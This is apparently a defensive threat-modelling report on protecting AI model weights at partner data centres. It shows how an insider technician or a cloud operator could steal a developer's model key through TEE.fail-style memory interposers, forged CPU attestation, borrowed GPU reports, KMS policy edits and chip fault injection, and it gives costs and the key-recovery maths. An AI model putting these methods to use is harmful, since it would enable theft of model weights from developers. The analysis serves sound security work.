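A discarded GPU keeps its burned-in identity key, which certifies its attestation keys. An attacker could take as long as necessary to extract that key, away from the site's cameras, and then try to pass off another device as that GPU. NVIDIA has no reason to revoke the certificate of a GPU it doesn't know is at risk. The developer can keep its own list of GPUs and CPUs that may receive keys, and remove each one when it leaves the site.

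### How much of the model one GPU holds

If the developer spreads the example model's 1 terabyte evenly across the 72 GPUs of an NVL72 rack, each GPU holds 1,000 ÷ 72, or about 13.9 gigabytes. An attacker who opened one package and read all of its memory would get about 1.4% of the weights, and would have to open the other 71 to get the rest. (This assumes that Rubin's HBM holds plaintext, as Hopper's does.)

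An even split is the best case for the developer. One copy of the model fills only about 5% of the rack's 20.7 terabytes of HBM, so the operator may run several copies to serve more users. Because four GPUs can hold a full copy, the rack has room for 18 copies. Each GPU then holds a quarter of the model, and an attacker who knows the layout needs only four GPU packages to get all of it.

With tensor parallelism, the software divides a single copy of the model by cutting each large weight matrix into strips and giving every GPU one strip from every layer. Each GPU's share of the weights is no larger as a result, and one GPU's strips can't generate text on their own.

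Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Each GPU holds different experts, but often also a full copy of the layers that every token passes through. If those shared layers make up 10% of the example model, each GPU holds 100 gigabytes of shared layers and 900 ÷ 72 = 12.5 gigabytes of experts, or 11.25% of the model in total. Each further package gives an attacker only 12.5 gigabytes of new weights. But the parts are complete and working, so the attacker might be able to build a weaker model from them without collecting every expert.

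| Arrangement in a 72-GPU rack | Weights on each GPU | Share from one package | Packages needed for all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, split evenly | 13.9 GB | 1.4% | 72 |
| One copy, experts split, shared layers on every GPU | 112.5 GB | 11.25% | 72 |
| Nine copies, eight GPUs each | 125 GB | 12.5% | 8 |
| Eighteen copies, four GPUs each | 250 GB | 25% | 4 |

Inference software may also duplicate heavily used experts or move them around, so the lead should ask for the layout in actual use.

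The same rack has 36 CPUs with 1.5 terabytes of memory each, so any one of them could hold the entire model. If the loading program reads the whole file before distributing it, all the weights are temporarily in one CPU's memory. If each CPU loads only what its own two GPUs need, it handles about 28 gigabytes, but a CPU that has the model key can still decrypt the whole model.

The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting each share with a different key and sending each CPU only the key it needs. Breaking into one CPU would then yield about 2.8% of an evenly split model. Separate keys protect less against a false attestation, because the attacker could request all 36 one after another, though a developer who reads the logs would have more chances to notice.

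### The route the keys take

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common way of delivering the model key. It uses a key management system (KMS), a server that holds keys and applies rules about who may use them:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with the model key, then encrypts the model key with a second key that stays in the KMS.
2. When the CVM starts, it creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and includes the public one in its signed attestation report.
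3. The KMS checks the report, decrypts the model key, encrypts it again with the CVM's public key and sends it.
4. The CVM recovers the model key with its private key.

In NVIDIA's version, software inside the CVM then passes the key in plaintext to the inference program. Someone listening to the network during this exchange learns nothing useful, but an attacker who can influence the check in step 3 receives the key without breaking any encryption.

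The most direct way for an attacker to decrypt the model is to change the policy of the key management service (KMS), since, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, anyone allowed to edit that policy can in effect decrypt the model. In their example, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights there, and makes a simple edit to the policy that grants the attacker permission to decrypt them.

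Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key management service (KMS). A cloud provider's built-in KMS is the most convenient, but the provider can reach it, so it doesn't protect the keys if the provider is also the partner. A KMS on the developer's own machine keeps the policy out of the partner's reach, but the developer has to build it securely and get the attestation checks right. A KMS inside the TEE at the site removes the outside connection, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding this option. However, it leaves the keys permanently on hardware the partner can touch, whereas a developer running its own KMS elsewhere can still refuse the next key request.

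NVIDIA's guidance for partner sites leaves some of these choices open. NVIDIA says its reference architecture lets a model provider keep "exclusive control of model weights" on a customer's premises. But in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider puts its keys and release policy in an "on-prem KMS". If that means the partner's premises, the partner has physical access to the server that controls who gets the keys. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allows the program that releases keys to run inside or outside the site's server cluster, and leaves the use of an external KMS to the operator.

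The list of approved measurements, called reference values, needs the same scrutiny. In NVIDIA's version of the flow for Kubernetes, the software that assigns programs to servers, the platform operator helps register these values. A partner who could add an entry might get altered software approved. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* instead makes the key-release authority the owner of the reference values, and the developer should take that role itself.

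If an attacker compromises the computers on which the developer builds its inference program, the malicious version will have the approved measurements and pass attestation without any forgery. An old version with a known flaw will also pass if nobody has removed it from the policy.

The partner can also trigger a request for the key at any time by restarting a server. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, but each restart prompts another request. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights, so that a request at an unexpected time fails.

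### The usual error

A review that concentrates on the memory chips may give too little attention to key release. An attacker with the encrypted file and one wrongly released model key gets all the weights without damaging any hardware, and the only trace may be a log entry that looks like a normal startup. The memory chips do hold plaintext, and NVIDIA explicitly excludes attacks on them. But with the example model split evenly across the rack, an attacker who opens one package can get only 1.4% of the weights and risks destroying the package.

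Even if the HBM were encrypted, a machine with a false attestation would still receive the model key, and the attacker could decrypt the weights without going near a GPU. The lead should therefore begin by listing everyone who can cause the KMS to approve a request. The list will include the people who edit the policy, maintain the reference values, build the inference program and run the KMS, as well as the chipmakers' staff who control firmware signing and certificates. Some of them may work for the partner.

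## Testing against a data-center technician

The technician in this test works for the partner or one of its contractors and opens servers as part of the job. A visit to a rack lasts a few minutes to a few hours. The technician can shut a server down, swap its memory modules and put it back into service. The technician has cheap tools but no chip laboratory, and can't keep a machine for weeks. One accomplice may have administrator rights on the servers. On RAND's scale, the technician is an SL3 insider unless an intelligence service is paying them.

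A data-center technician used to look like a minor threat, because tapping the connection between a processor and its memory took expensive equipment. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues used such a tap to learn which addresses a protected program was using. *TEE.fail*, a 2026 conference poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites that work and puts the equipment cost at around $170,000. In September and October 2025, academic teams published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that each used a homemade interposer and cost about $1,000 or less.

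All three attacks target the CPU's memory, not the GPU. They still put model weights at risk because the GPU's TEE depends on a confidential VM (CVM), which receives the model key before the GPU receives anything.

### Deterministic memory encryption

An interposer on the CPU's memory records only ciphertext, but the encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext C depends on nothing except the key K, the address A and the data P:

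C = E(K, A, P)

As long as the key stays the same, equal data at one address always gives equal ciphertext. In this invented example, a program writes four times:

| Write | Address | Data | Ciphertext the interposer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | yes | 7F |
| 2 | 100 | no | 2C |
| 3 | 200 | yes | E1 |
| 4 | 100 | yes | 7F |

An observer without the key can see that writes 1 and 4 were the same. If the observer can also make the machine write "yes" to address 100 and see the resulting ciphertext, 7F, they will know that 7F means "yes" at that address from then on. The observer needs a separate dictionary for address 200, because the address affects the ciphertext.

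A real processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. A block can hold 2^128 different values, far too many for a dictionary, so matching works only where the attacker can narrow the data down to a few candidates. Intel describes the targets of these attacks as "low entropy data", and model weights don't fit that description well. One block holds 32 of the example model's 4-bit weights, which allows 16^32, or 2^128, combinations. Some combinations are likelier than others, but guessing them for a terabyte of blocks, with a new dictionary for every address, isn't practical. A technician with a recorder would therefore not read the weights out of CPU memory this way. Cryptographic keys are an easier target because software often processes a key a few bits at a time.

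Chip designers can prevent this matching by adding a number n that changes with every write, so that C = E(K, A, n, P) and repeated data looks different each time. Intel did this in an earlier TEE for consumer processors, but the chip must keep track of n for every piece of protected memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel moved to deterministic encryption on servers to raise the amount of memory it could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that Intel discontinued the consumer version partly because of its performance.

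### WireTap and Battering RAM on older memory

WireTap and Battering RAM both attacked SGX on machines with DDR4, the server memory generation before the current DDR5. SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. SGX also matters to CVMs because Intel's TDX relies on SGX enclaves to sign its attestation reports.

In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University fitted a passive interposer, which only records memory traffic. They slowed that traffic so that a cheap logic analyzer, which captures digital signals, could keep up. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) explains that they wrote known values, noted the resulting ciphertext and used this dictionary to recover the key with which the machine signs attestation reports. The equipment cost about $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel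 WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted the key within 45 minutes.

The WireTap team then used forged reports against blockchain networks that rely on SGX. On the test version of one of them, Secret Network, a machine with a forged report joined as a trusted member and received the network's secret seed, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Similarly, a thief of model weights would want the developer's key server to accept a forged report and release a key.

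Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that cost under $50. The interposer interferes with the memory's address signals so that two addresses lead to the same physical location. An attacker can then copy a victim's ciphertext into memory that belongs to the attacker's own enclave. The CPU decrypts it there because it cannot detect that the data came from somewhere else. The researchers used this method to read and change the contents of SGX enclaves.

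On AMD machines, Battering RAM defeated attestation without stealing a key. When a CVM starts, AMD's security processor computes a hash of its initial contents. The researchers recorded the encrypted hash of a legitimate CVM and replayed it while an altered CVM was starting, so the security processor attested the altered one as genuine. Nothing in that report would cause a developer's key server to reject it.

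Intel and AMD had already responded to BadRAM, a 2024 attack of this type, with updates that check for duplicate addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM evades this check by creating the duplicates after startup. Jo Van Bulck of KU Leuven said that it works for an attacker with "limited physical access to a server's motherboard", which a technician would have.

In a comparison published on October 22, 2025, Keysight wrote that neither attack applied directly to DDR5 or to Intel's TDX. TEE.fail, which appeared six days later, applied to both.

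### TEE.fail on current servers

Chuang and colleagues tapped DDR5 memory in servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel says fourth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 are also affected. The researchers built the interposer from secondhand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the signals with outdated logic analyzers not designed for the purpose. The whole setup cost less than $1,000. They also built a portable version that fits in a briefcase. The Ritual employee wrote that an attack takes about 15 minutes, which presumably excludes the time needed to build the device and learn to use it.

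The equipment could record only one memory channel. Intel servers need at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total, to enable TDX or SGX, so the equipment missed most of the traffic. The researchers worked out how the processor spreads addresses over the modules and modified the operating-system kernel to place the data they wanted on the recorded channel. They also forced the processor to access memory instead of its internal cache, and controlled the timing of the protected program so that the recording matched its steps.

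All of this requires full control of the host's software. The result is still a valid test of TEEs, which are supposed to withstand a malicious administrator. But a technician who fits an interposer would also need that control to carry out the attack.

### One signature was enough

The target on Intel machines was the Provisioning Certification Key, which each processor uses to certify the keys that sign its attestation reports. Both SGX and TDX depend on this key, and Intel issues a certificate for it.

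Chuang and colleagues recovered the signing key from a single signing operation. Each signature uses a new secret number, k, and the software must multiply a point on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, it first fills a table with precomputed results, then processes k in small chunks, using each chunk to select one entry. With 4-bit chunks, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k has 64 chunks. An observer who has matched ciphertexts to the 16 entries can follow the selections to recover k, 4 bits at a time.

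Once k is known, the private key d follows from the standard formula for this kind of signature:

s = (h + r × d) / k, so d = (s × k − h) / r

Here r and s are the two parts of the signature and h is the hash of the signed message, all of which the observer can obtain. (The arithmetic is modulo a fixed large number.)

The processor the researchers attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning it had every required security update. With the processor's key, they certified their own signing keys and could then forge any SGX or TDX report. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's standard verification at the highest trust level.

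An attacker needs to steal only one processor's key, even though each processor has its own and the theft doesn't expose the others. Keysight points out that a verifier can't tell whether a report came from a processor with a stolen key, and calls the result "Break Once, Run Everywhere". Intel can revoke the certificate, but only after someone notices the theft and reports it.

### Secrets other than attestation keys

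A chipmaker might respond by protecting its attestation keys better than other data. To test whether that would be enough, Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network again, this time without using the attestation key. They used the interposer to take a private key directly from the network's own enclave, then used that key to obtain the master key that all of the network's validators share.

An attacker might similarly steal the temporary private key that a CVM uses to decrypt the model key. An attacker who recovered this private key from memory and had recorded the network traffic could decrypt the model key without forging anything. Nobody has demonstrated this against a model, and the difficulty would depend on how the loading program implements its cryptography.

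On AMD's Zen 5 machines, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a CVM. These processors can hide ciphertext from a malicious hypervisor, and the library's code is written to avoid revealing secrets through its timing, but neither precaution helps against a device recording traffic on the memory wires. The poster does not report extracting an AMD attestation key. Sakurai notes that Intel's attestation keys are in main memory, where an interposer can reach them.

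| Attack | Memory and TEEs | Cost | Action of the interposer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4; Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Records | Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4; Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Redirects memory accesses | Contents of SGX enclaves; false attestation of an altered AMD CVM |
| TEE.fail | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Records | Intel attestation key; signing keys from inside an AMD CVM |

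The three teams tested only Intel and AMD processors. NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks use NVIDIA's own Arm-based CPUs, so these results don't show whether a technician could do the same there. Before relying on such a rack, a developer should ask NVIDIA whether the CPU encrypts its memory and whether writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext.

### A GPU report borrowed from another machine

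TEE.fail also defeated attestation for NVIDIA GPUs, without anyone opening, probing or tapping a GPU. The researchers used dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running packaged applications in Intel CVMs, to run a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

The attackers took a real report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, without forging NVIDIA's signature. This worked because the report showed that a genuine GPU was in confidential mode but did not tie that GPU to a particular CVM. Verifiers usually prevent reuse of an old report by sending a random number that the GPU must include in its answer. This shows that the report is new but not where the GPU is, because the attacker can pass the number on to a distant GPU and return its answer.

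The CVM is supposed to link the CPU's report to the GPU's. Approved software inside a genuine CVM checks the GPU it is connected to, and the CPU's report is the developer's evidence that this software is running. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can claim to be running the approved software while running different software that supplies any GPU report the attacker chooses.

An attacker can therefore use a forged CPU report and a borrowed GPU report to satisfy a key server that checks both. The server then sends the developer's model key to a program the attacker controls, without the attacker having to break the protection on the partner's GPUs.

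### How chipmakers and operators responded

Intel and AMD kept the attack out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale, cannot change the memory encryption. Servers already in use will therefore remain vulnerable until they are replaced.

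Data-center security, which people who run TEEs in large clouds cite as a defense, is weaker against a technician than against a stranger. The Ritual employee describes armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centers, and considers an interposer attack "loud" because someone has to bring in the equipment, install it on a live system and get the data out. These obstacles would probably stop a stranger, but a technician is allowed past the guards and locks, and carries tools and opens servers as part of the job. The employee concedes in the same post that brief access through an insider would be enough. A partner site may also have much less security than Google.

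Users of TEEs have changed faster than the chipmakers. According to the post, every blockchain network that published a response either already had controls on who could join or added them afterwards, so a valid attestation report alone is not enough to join. A developer who sends a model key to any machine with a valid report would be taking a risk that these networks avoid, and with a more valuable secret than most of theirs.

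The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief's attack might never become public. A forged attestation report passes the same checks as a real one, and once an interposer is removed, nothing in the server's logs identifies it.

### What changed in 2026

Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic because the fix would require redesigning the encryption engine inside the CPU.

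Newer GPU attestation designs check the CPU and GPU together but do not bind them to each other. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that examines an Intel TDX report along with an NVIDIA report. Intel offers a service that handles both in one request, but according to its documentation, the service collects "independent evidence" for each. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a mismatch in either the CPU's or the GPU's evidence leads to a refusal. This check would catch a GPU with the wrong firmware, but it might not detect that the right GPU is in the wrong building.

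*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a deployment that goes further by placing the NVIDIA report inside the Intel report before the CPU signs it, "binding both into a single cryptographic proof". This prevents an attacker from swapping in a different GPU report after the CPU has signed. Each machine also repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes. But whoever holds a stolen Intel key can put a report borrowed from another GPU in the same field, sign the combination, and do so again at each attestation for as long as the key remains valid.

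Even a perfect link between GPU and CVM would not solve the developer's problem. The attacker would have to use a GPU connected to the machine making the request, but a partner site has plenty of those. The model key would still go first to software on the CPU, and the attacker could still forge a CPU report to hide what that software is. Binding the GPU to the CVM is useful because it stops attackers from using GPUs elsewhere, but the defense against TEE.fail has to start with protecting the CPU's attestation key.

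An administrator may not need a technician. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The attacker can then vouch for other machines, much as the TEE.fail researchers did with Intel's key. Milan is an older generation that uses DDR4 memory. A developer can avoid this attack by refusing to send keys to Milan machines, provided the key server checks the processor model.

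The Ritual employee's post describes another attack, BadAML, in which the host gives a CVM malicious hardware-configuration tables at startup. The CVM's kernel runs code from these tables, and that code can read and change the CVM's private memory. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on AMD hardware. Intel's TDX can include the tables in its measurements if the operator configures it correctly, so the lead should ask whether the site's attestation covers them.

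### What the technician can do alone

A technician without administrator rights could fit a recorder to a production server and collect ciphertext, but would struggle to use it. The data of interest would be scattered over many memory channels, and the technician couldn't steer it to the recorded channel or control the timing of the protected program. Fitting the device also requires shutting the server down, which ends the CVM and triggers a new key request on restart. The developer might notice that request, although servers restart for ordinary reasons too.

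An attestation key is a more realistic target. It belongs to the processor rather than to any customer's CVM, so the thief doesn't need the developer's software to be running. A technician who takes a server out of service for repair may be able to start it from another drive, which would give them full control of its operating system without anyone's help. Firmware passwords and restrictions on what the server will start make this harder. This scenario is an inference from how TEE.fail works, and the poster does not describe a trial in a working data center. But it would be unwise to assume that an attack needs two people because it requires kernel control.

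If the developer's key server accepts any genuine, updated Intel processor, the attacker might not need one of the partner's servers, because a key from a secondhand machine would work. A list of permitted processors forces the thief to take the key from a processor on the list, but the technician services those processors at the partner site. Location checks have the same limit. Sakurai's design leaves out of scope attackers who can physically reach the endorsed organization's machines.

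A lone technician who has the key still needs the encrypted weights, which are on storage that other staff manage. The forged report must also contain the measurements of the approved software, and the developer's key server may accept connections only from certain networks.

### What an accomplice adds

An administrator can supply most of what is missing. Every genuine report contains the approved measurements, so they are not secret in the way a key is. The administrator may also be able to copy the encrypted file. For the example model, copying would take about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection (8 trillion bits at 10 billion bits per second), and the file would fit on one portable drive. Most important, the administrator can send the forged request from the site's own network at a time when a restart looks normal.

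Together, the two could plausibly obtain the whole model with about $1,000 of equipment. Research teams have demonstrated the central steps: extracting the Intel key, forging the CPU's report, borrowing the GPU's report and using a forged report to obtain a secret from a remote system. Nobody has publicly combined these steps to steal a frontier model's weights. The remaining obstacles are the developer's checks on who requests a key, when and from which machine.

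The pair could instead attack a running CVM with an interposer and control of the host. This is the closest match to what TEE.fail showed on current AMD servers, where it took keys from within the CVM. This option is harder because the administrator has to steer and time a production system's memory traffic while the recording equipment is attached, and because the developer's program may use its keys in ways that reveal less.

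### What remains out of reach

Neither person can read the weights in a GPU's HBM with this equipment. A memory interposer needs a socket, which HBM doesn't have, and nothing in WireTap, Battering RAM or TEE.fail would help either of them open a GPU package.

A recording of the PCIe connection is also of little use by itself, because the encryption there is not deterministic, so the dictionary method fails. To decrypt the recording, the pair would have to get the session keys out of the CVM. None of the three attacks revealed the secret key inside an NVIDIA GPU, and the TEE.fail researchers needed a genuine GPU to sign the report they borrowed.

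It is less clear whether a technician could read NVLink traffic on Hopper servers. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the unencrypted traffic between GPUs, but adds that NVLink is proprietary and that an instrument able to decode it may be hard to get. That probably rules out a technician with $1,000 and an afternoon, but it offers little assurance against anyone who can build their own instruments. A developer who needs several GPUs per model can avoid the problem by choosing Blackwell.

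## Testing against a cloud operator with a hardware laboratory

The operator in this test is the partner company, or people acting with its authority. It owns the servers, runs the host software and has specialists who can open and examine chips. It could match the 100 people and $10 million that RAND assumes for an SL4 attacker, although RAND was describing state-backed groups.

### What ownership adds

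Unlike a technician, who has to finish before anyone notices, a cloud operator can spend a year on an attack and practice on spare GPUs identical to the ones that will hold the weights. The operator also controls the power supply and cooling, so it can push chips outside their specified voltage and temperature ranges, where they make errors.

The operator's control of the host also helps it hide an attack. Operators update a GPU's firmware, move the GPU to another virtual machine and remove it from a server as routine maintenance, so a developer who sees these events can't treat them as signs of an attack.

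The operator can also move the machine. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out that an attestation report certifies what code is running and on what kind of processor, but not where the processor is. An operator could shut a server down, which erases the weights, and take it to a hardware laboratory. When the server restarts there, its CPU and GPU sign genuine reports. A list of permitted chips doesn't help, because these chips are on it, and the operator can route the key request through the data center's network so that it appears to come from there. The developer's key server then sends the model key, and the weights load on the machine in the laboratory.

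Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a signature from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip whose certificate the cloud company issues. The signature ties the CVM to a particular server that the company vouches for. This could expose a partner who claims to rent servers from a large cloud company but secretly runs the model in its own building. It can't expose an attack by the cloud company itself, which issues the certificates and could move the whole server, including its TPM, into its laboratory.

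### Ways into a chip

In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the chip package, removes the covering layers, and then reads signals from the exposed wiring or alters the circuit. One tool for this is the focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits metal at microscopic scale.

Semi-invasive attacks include fault injection, in which the attacker briefly disturbs the chip, for example with a dip in voltage, to cause an error. If the error occurs while the chip is checking a signature, the chip may accept firmware it should reject.

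A chip stores its built-in secrets in fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer sets permanently. An attacker can try to read the fuses physically or take over the part of the chip that is allowed to read them. The published attacks on server processors described below did not require examining the fuses under a microscope.

Spare chips matter most for invasive attacks, because opening a GPU package is likely to destroy it. If nine attempts in ten fail and each GPU in the rack holds a quarter of the example model, the operator must succeed once for each quarter, which would take 40 GPUs on average. An operator could write off 40 ruined GPUs as hardware failures, while a technician could not hide that many.

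### Precedents on server processors

The clearest precedent is an attack on AMD's secure processor, a small separate core inside each AMD server CPU that manages the keys of CVMs and signs their attestation reports. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) used brief voltage drops to make this processor accept their own firmware. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, every CPU generation that then supported AMD's CVMs. The equipment was a $30 microcontroller and a $12 flash memory programmer.

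Preparing the Zen 3 server took less than four hours. The equipment then ran unattended and made about 1,100 attempts per hour. Between 0.13% and 0.2% of them succeeded, and the average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. The microcontroller was small enough to fit inside a standard server case.

On a Zen 2 server, Buhren and Krachenfels installed firmware that ignored a customer's ban on debugging, and could then decrypt a virtual machine's memory. They also extracted the secrets from which the processors derive their attestation keys. An attacker can extract these secrets from a processor bought for that purpose, then use them to forge attestation reports from anywhere. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about them.

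Intel processors had a similar problem. In VoltPillager, published the same year, Chen and colleagues injected faults into SGX enclaves through wires they attached to the connection between the CPU and its voltage regulator. Buhren and Krachenfels note that this worked even on machines that Intel had patched to block software access to the same voltage controls.

Neither team tested Zen 4 or Zen 5, which AMD has since released. In 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack on Zen 3 servers (sold as EPYC Milan), so an operator with those servers no longer needs a laboratory to extract the chip's root secret. The two researchers, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, exploited a 2021 flaw in how the chip loads firmware, and then a missing safeguard that let them write to the secret fuses. They recovered the root secret one bit at a time by checking whether each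 write changed the chip's attestation key.

### What researchers have shown on data-center GPUs

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated reading the HBM of a running data-center GPU, or extracting the burned-in key of an H100 or a later model. The nearest results concern other NVIDIA products. Researchers have used voltage faults to bypass the boot security of an NVIDIA car chip used in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system.

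Two software attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, target graphics cards. They use Rowhammer, which reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighboring rows flip. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a report that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000. The attackers corrupted the tables that control access to memory, which let them read and write the GPU's memory. This is a concern for a design like NVIDIA's, which relies on access control to protect plaintext weights. But these cards use GDDR6 memory rather than HBM, and the attacks did not target a GPU in confidential mode.

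The lack of a publicly demonstrated attack is weak evidence of safety. Few academic groups can practice on a data-center GPU, because it is expensive to destroy and its internal design is secret, but a cloud operator already has the GPUs.

Buhren and Krachenfels cite an NVIDIA patent application for a countermeasure, a circuit that raises an alarm when the voltage changes suddenly. They call the idea promising but warn that the circuit might miss some disturbances. A developer should ask NVIDIA whether its current GPUs contain such a circuit.

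The GPU's attestation design also helps. Gu and colleagues report that only one internal processor can read the burned-in key. The attestation key depends on the firmware's contents, as Buhren and Krachenfels recommended for AMD. If a fault makes the GPU run altered firmware, the resulting key should not match the key for the approved firmware. To forge a valid attestation report, the attacker would have to get the burned-in key itself.

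In principle, the holder of that key could build a device that poses as a protected GPU. A genuine CVM would then check the device, agree on session keys with it and send it the weights. The attack could succeed even if the CPU's protection were perfect, but the device would have to imitate a GPU well enough to work with NVIDIA's driver.

### Scoring an attack

European certification bodies compare attacks with a points system called attack potential. A 2025 document from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, gives the rules for products such as payment terminals and the tamper-resistant modules that banks use to store keys. The European Commission had not yet adopted this version when ENISA published it. The document does not cover GPUs, so the scores below are an illustration, not a certification result.

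An evaluator scores the complete attack in two phases, identification and exploitation. Identification covers developing the attack and proving that it works. Exploitation covers repeating it on another device, using instructions written during identification. The evaluator assigns points for each factor in both phases and adds them up, with a higher total meaning a harder attack.

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
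|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; up to a day 1/2; up to a week 2/3; up to a month 3/4; longer 5/7 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 1/1; expert 2/3; expert in several fields 5/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 3/4 |
| Samples | Non-functional 1/1; functional 2/2; fully operational 4/4. Multiply by 1.5 for two devices, 2 for three or four, 4 for five to ten, 5 for more |
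| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialized 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0/0; under an hour 1/1; under a day 2/3; a week or more 4/5 |

Time means working time, with 8 hours to a day and 40 to a week. Time when equipment runs unattended is divided by three, because the equipment can run around the clock. The window of opportunity measures how much access the attacker needs while at risk of detection. If the attack needs more access than the attacker can get, the evaluator treats it as impossible.

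The total shows what kind of attacker the product resists:

| Total | Resists attackers with this potential |
|---|---|
| Below 14 | No rating |
| 14 to 15.5 | Basic |
| 16 to 24.5 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 25 to 34.5 | Moderate |
| 35 or more | High |

### The technician and the operator compared

The table below scores two attacks. The first uses the TEE.fail method to take an Intel CPU's attestation key with a memory recorder, and is scored for both attackers. The second extracts a GPU's burned-in key in a laboratory, which only the operator could attempt. Each cell gives identification points plus exploitation points, and "(A)" marks an assumption.

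| Factor | Technician: CPU key | Operator: CPU key | Operator: GPU key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 + 2 (A) | 3 + 2 (A) | 5 + 4 (A) |
| Expertise | 2 + 1 (A) | 2 + 1 (A) | 5 + 3 (A) |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 3 + 0 (A) |
| Samples | 4 + 4 (A) | 4 + 4 (A) | 8 + 4 (A) |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 5 + 6 (A) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 + 3 (A) | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| **Total** | **26 (Moderate)** | **23 (Enhanced-Basic)** | **43 (High)** |

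The rating for the CPU key assumes that an expert prepares for a month with one practice machine, and that a proficient person then works on the target for a few hours. The method is public, so the attack gets no points for knowledge. ENISA classes signal analyzers as specialized equipment, although the ones the TEE.fail team used were cheap.

The estimate for the GPU key assumes that specialists in different fields spend several months on identification work and need sensitive design information. It also assumes that they practice on five to ten dead GPUs (1 × 4 points) and confirm the result on one working GPU (4 points). ENISA classes a focused ion beam as specialized, but it counts several different specialized test benches together as bespoke. It does not count the design information again in the exploitation phase.

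The operator scores three points less than the technician for the same attack because nobody limits its access to the machine, and this moves the attack down a band. If the technician could finish within an hour, the technician's total would fall to 22, in the same band as the operator's. The scores cover the attack only up to obtaining the attestation key. The operator needs no accomplice for the remaining steps because it already stores the encrypted weights and runs the network.

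The GPU attack would still score 36, in the High band, if it required specialized instead of bespoke equipment and an expert in only one field for identification. But an operator with vulnerable Intel servers would have little reason to open a GPU, because the memory attack on those servers is easier. Attacks on the GPU matter more in NVIDIA's Grace and Vera racks, because nobody has shown that the memory attack works on their CPUs.

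ENISA's method probably overstates the difficulty for an operator. It adds points for each sample an attacker needs because an ordinary attacker has to buy or steal them, but an operator already has many. Removing the sample points, which ENISA's rules don't allow, would reduce the score for the GPU attack to 31 (Moderate) and for the operator's CPU attack to 15 (Basic). The equipment points would also fall for a company that already runs a failure-analysis laboratory.

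### One machine or a whole product line

A successful attack on one chip may expose only that chip or give the attacker a method that works on every chip of the same model. How to fix the flaw depends on where it is.

| What the attacker has | Example | Repair | Limit of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | Intel key taken with a memory recorder | Revoke that chip's certificate | The attacker can take another chip's key |
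| A flaw in firmware that the maker can update | AMD's microcode loader | Update, and reject reports from older versions | Fails if the attacker has the chip's root secret |
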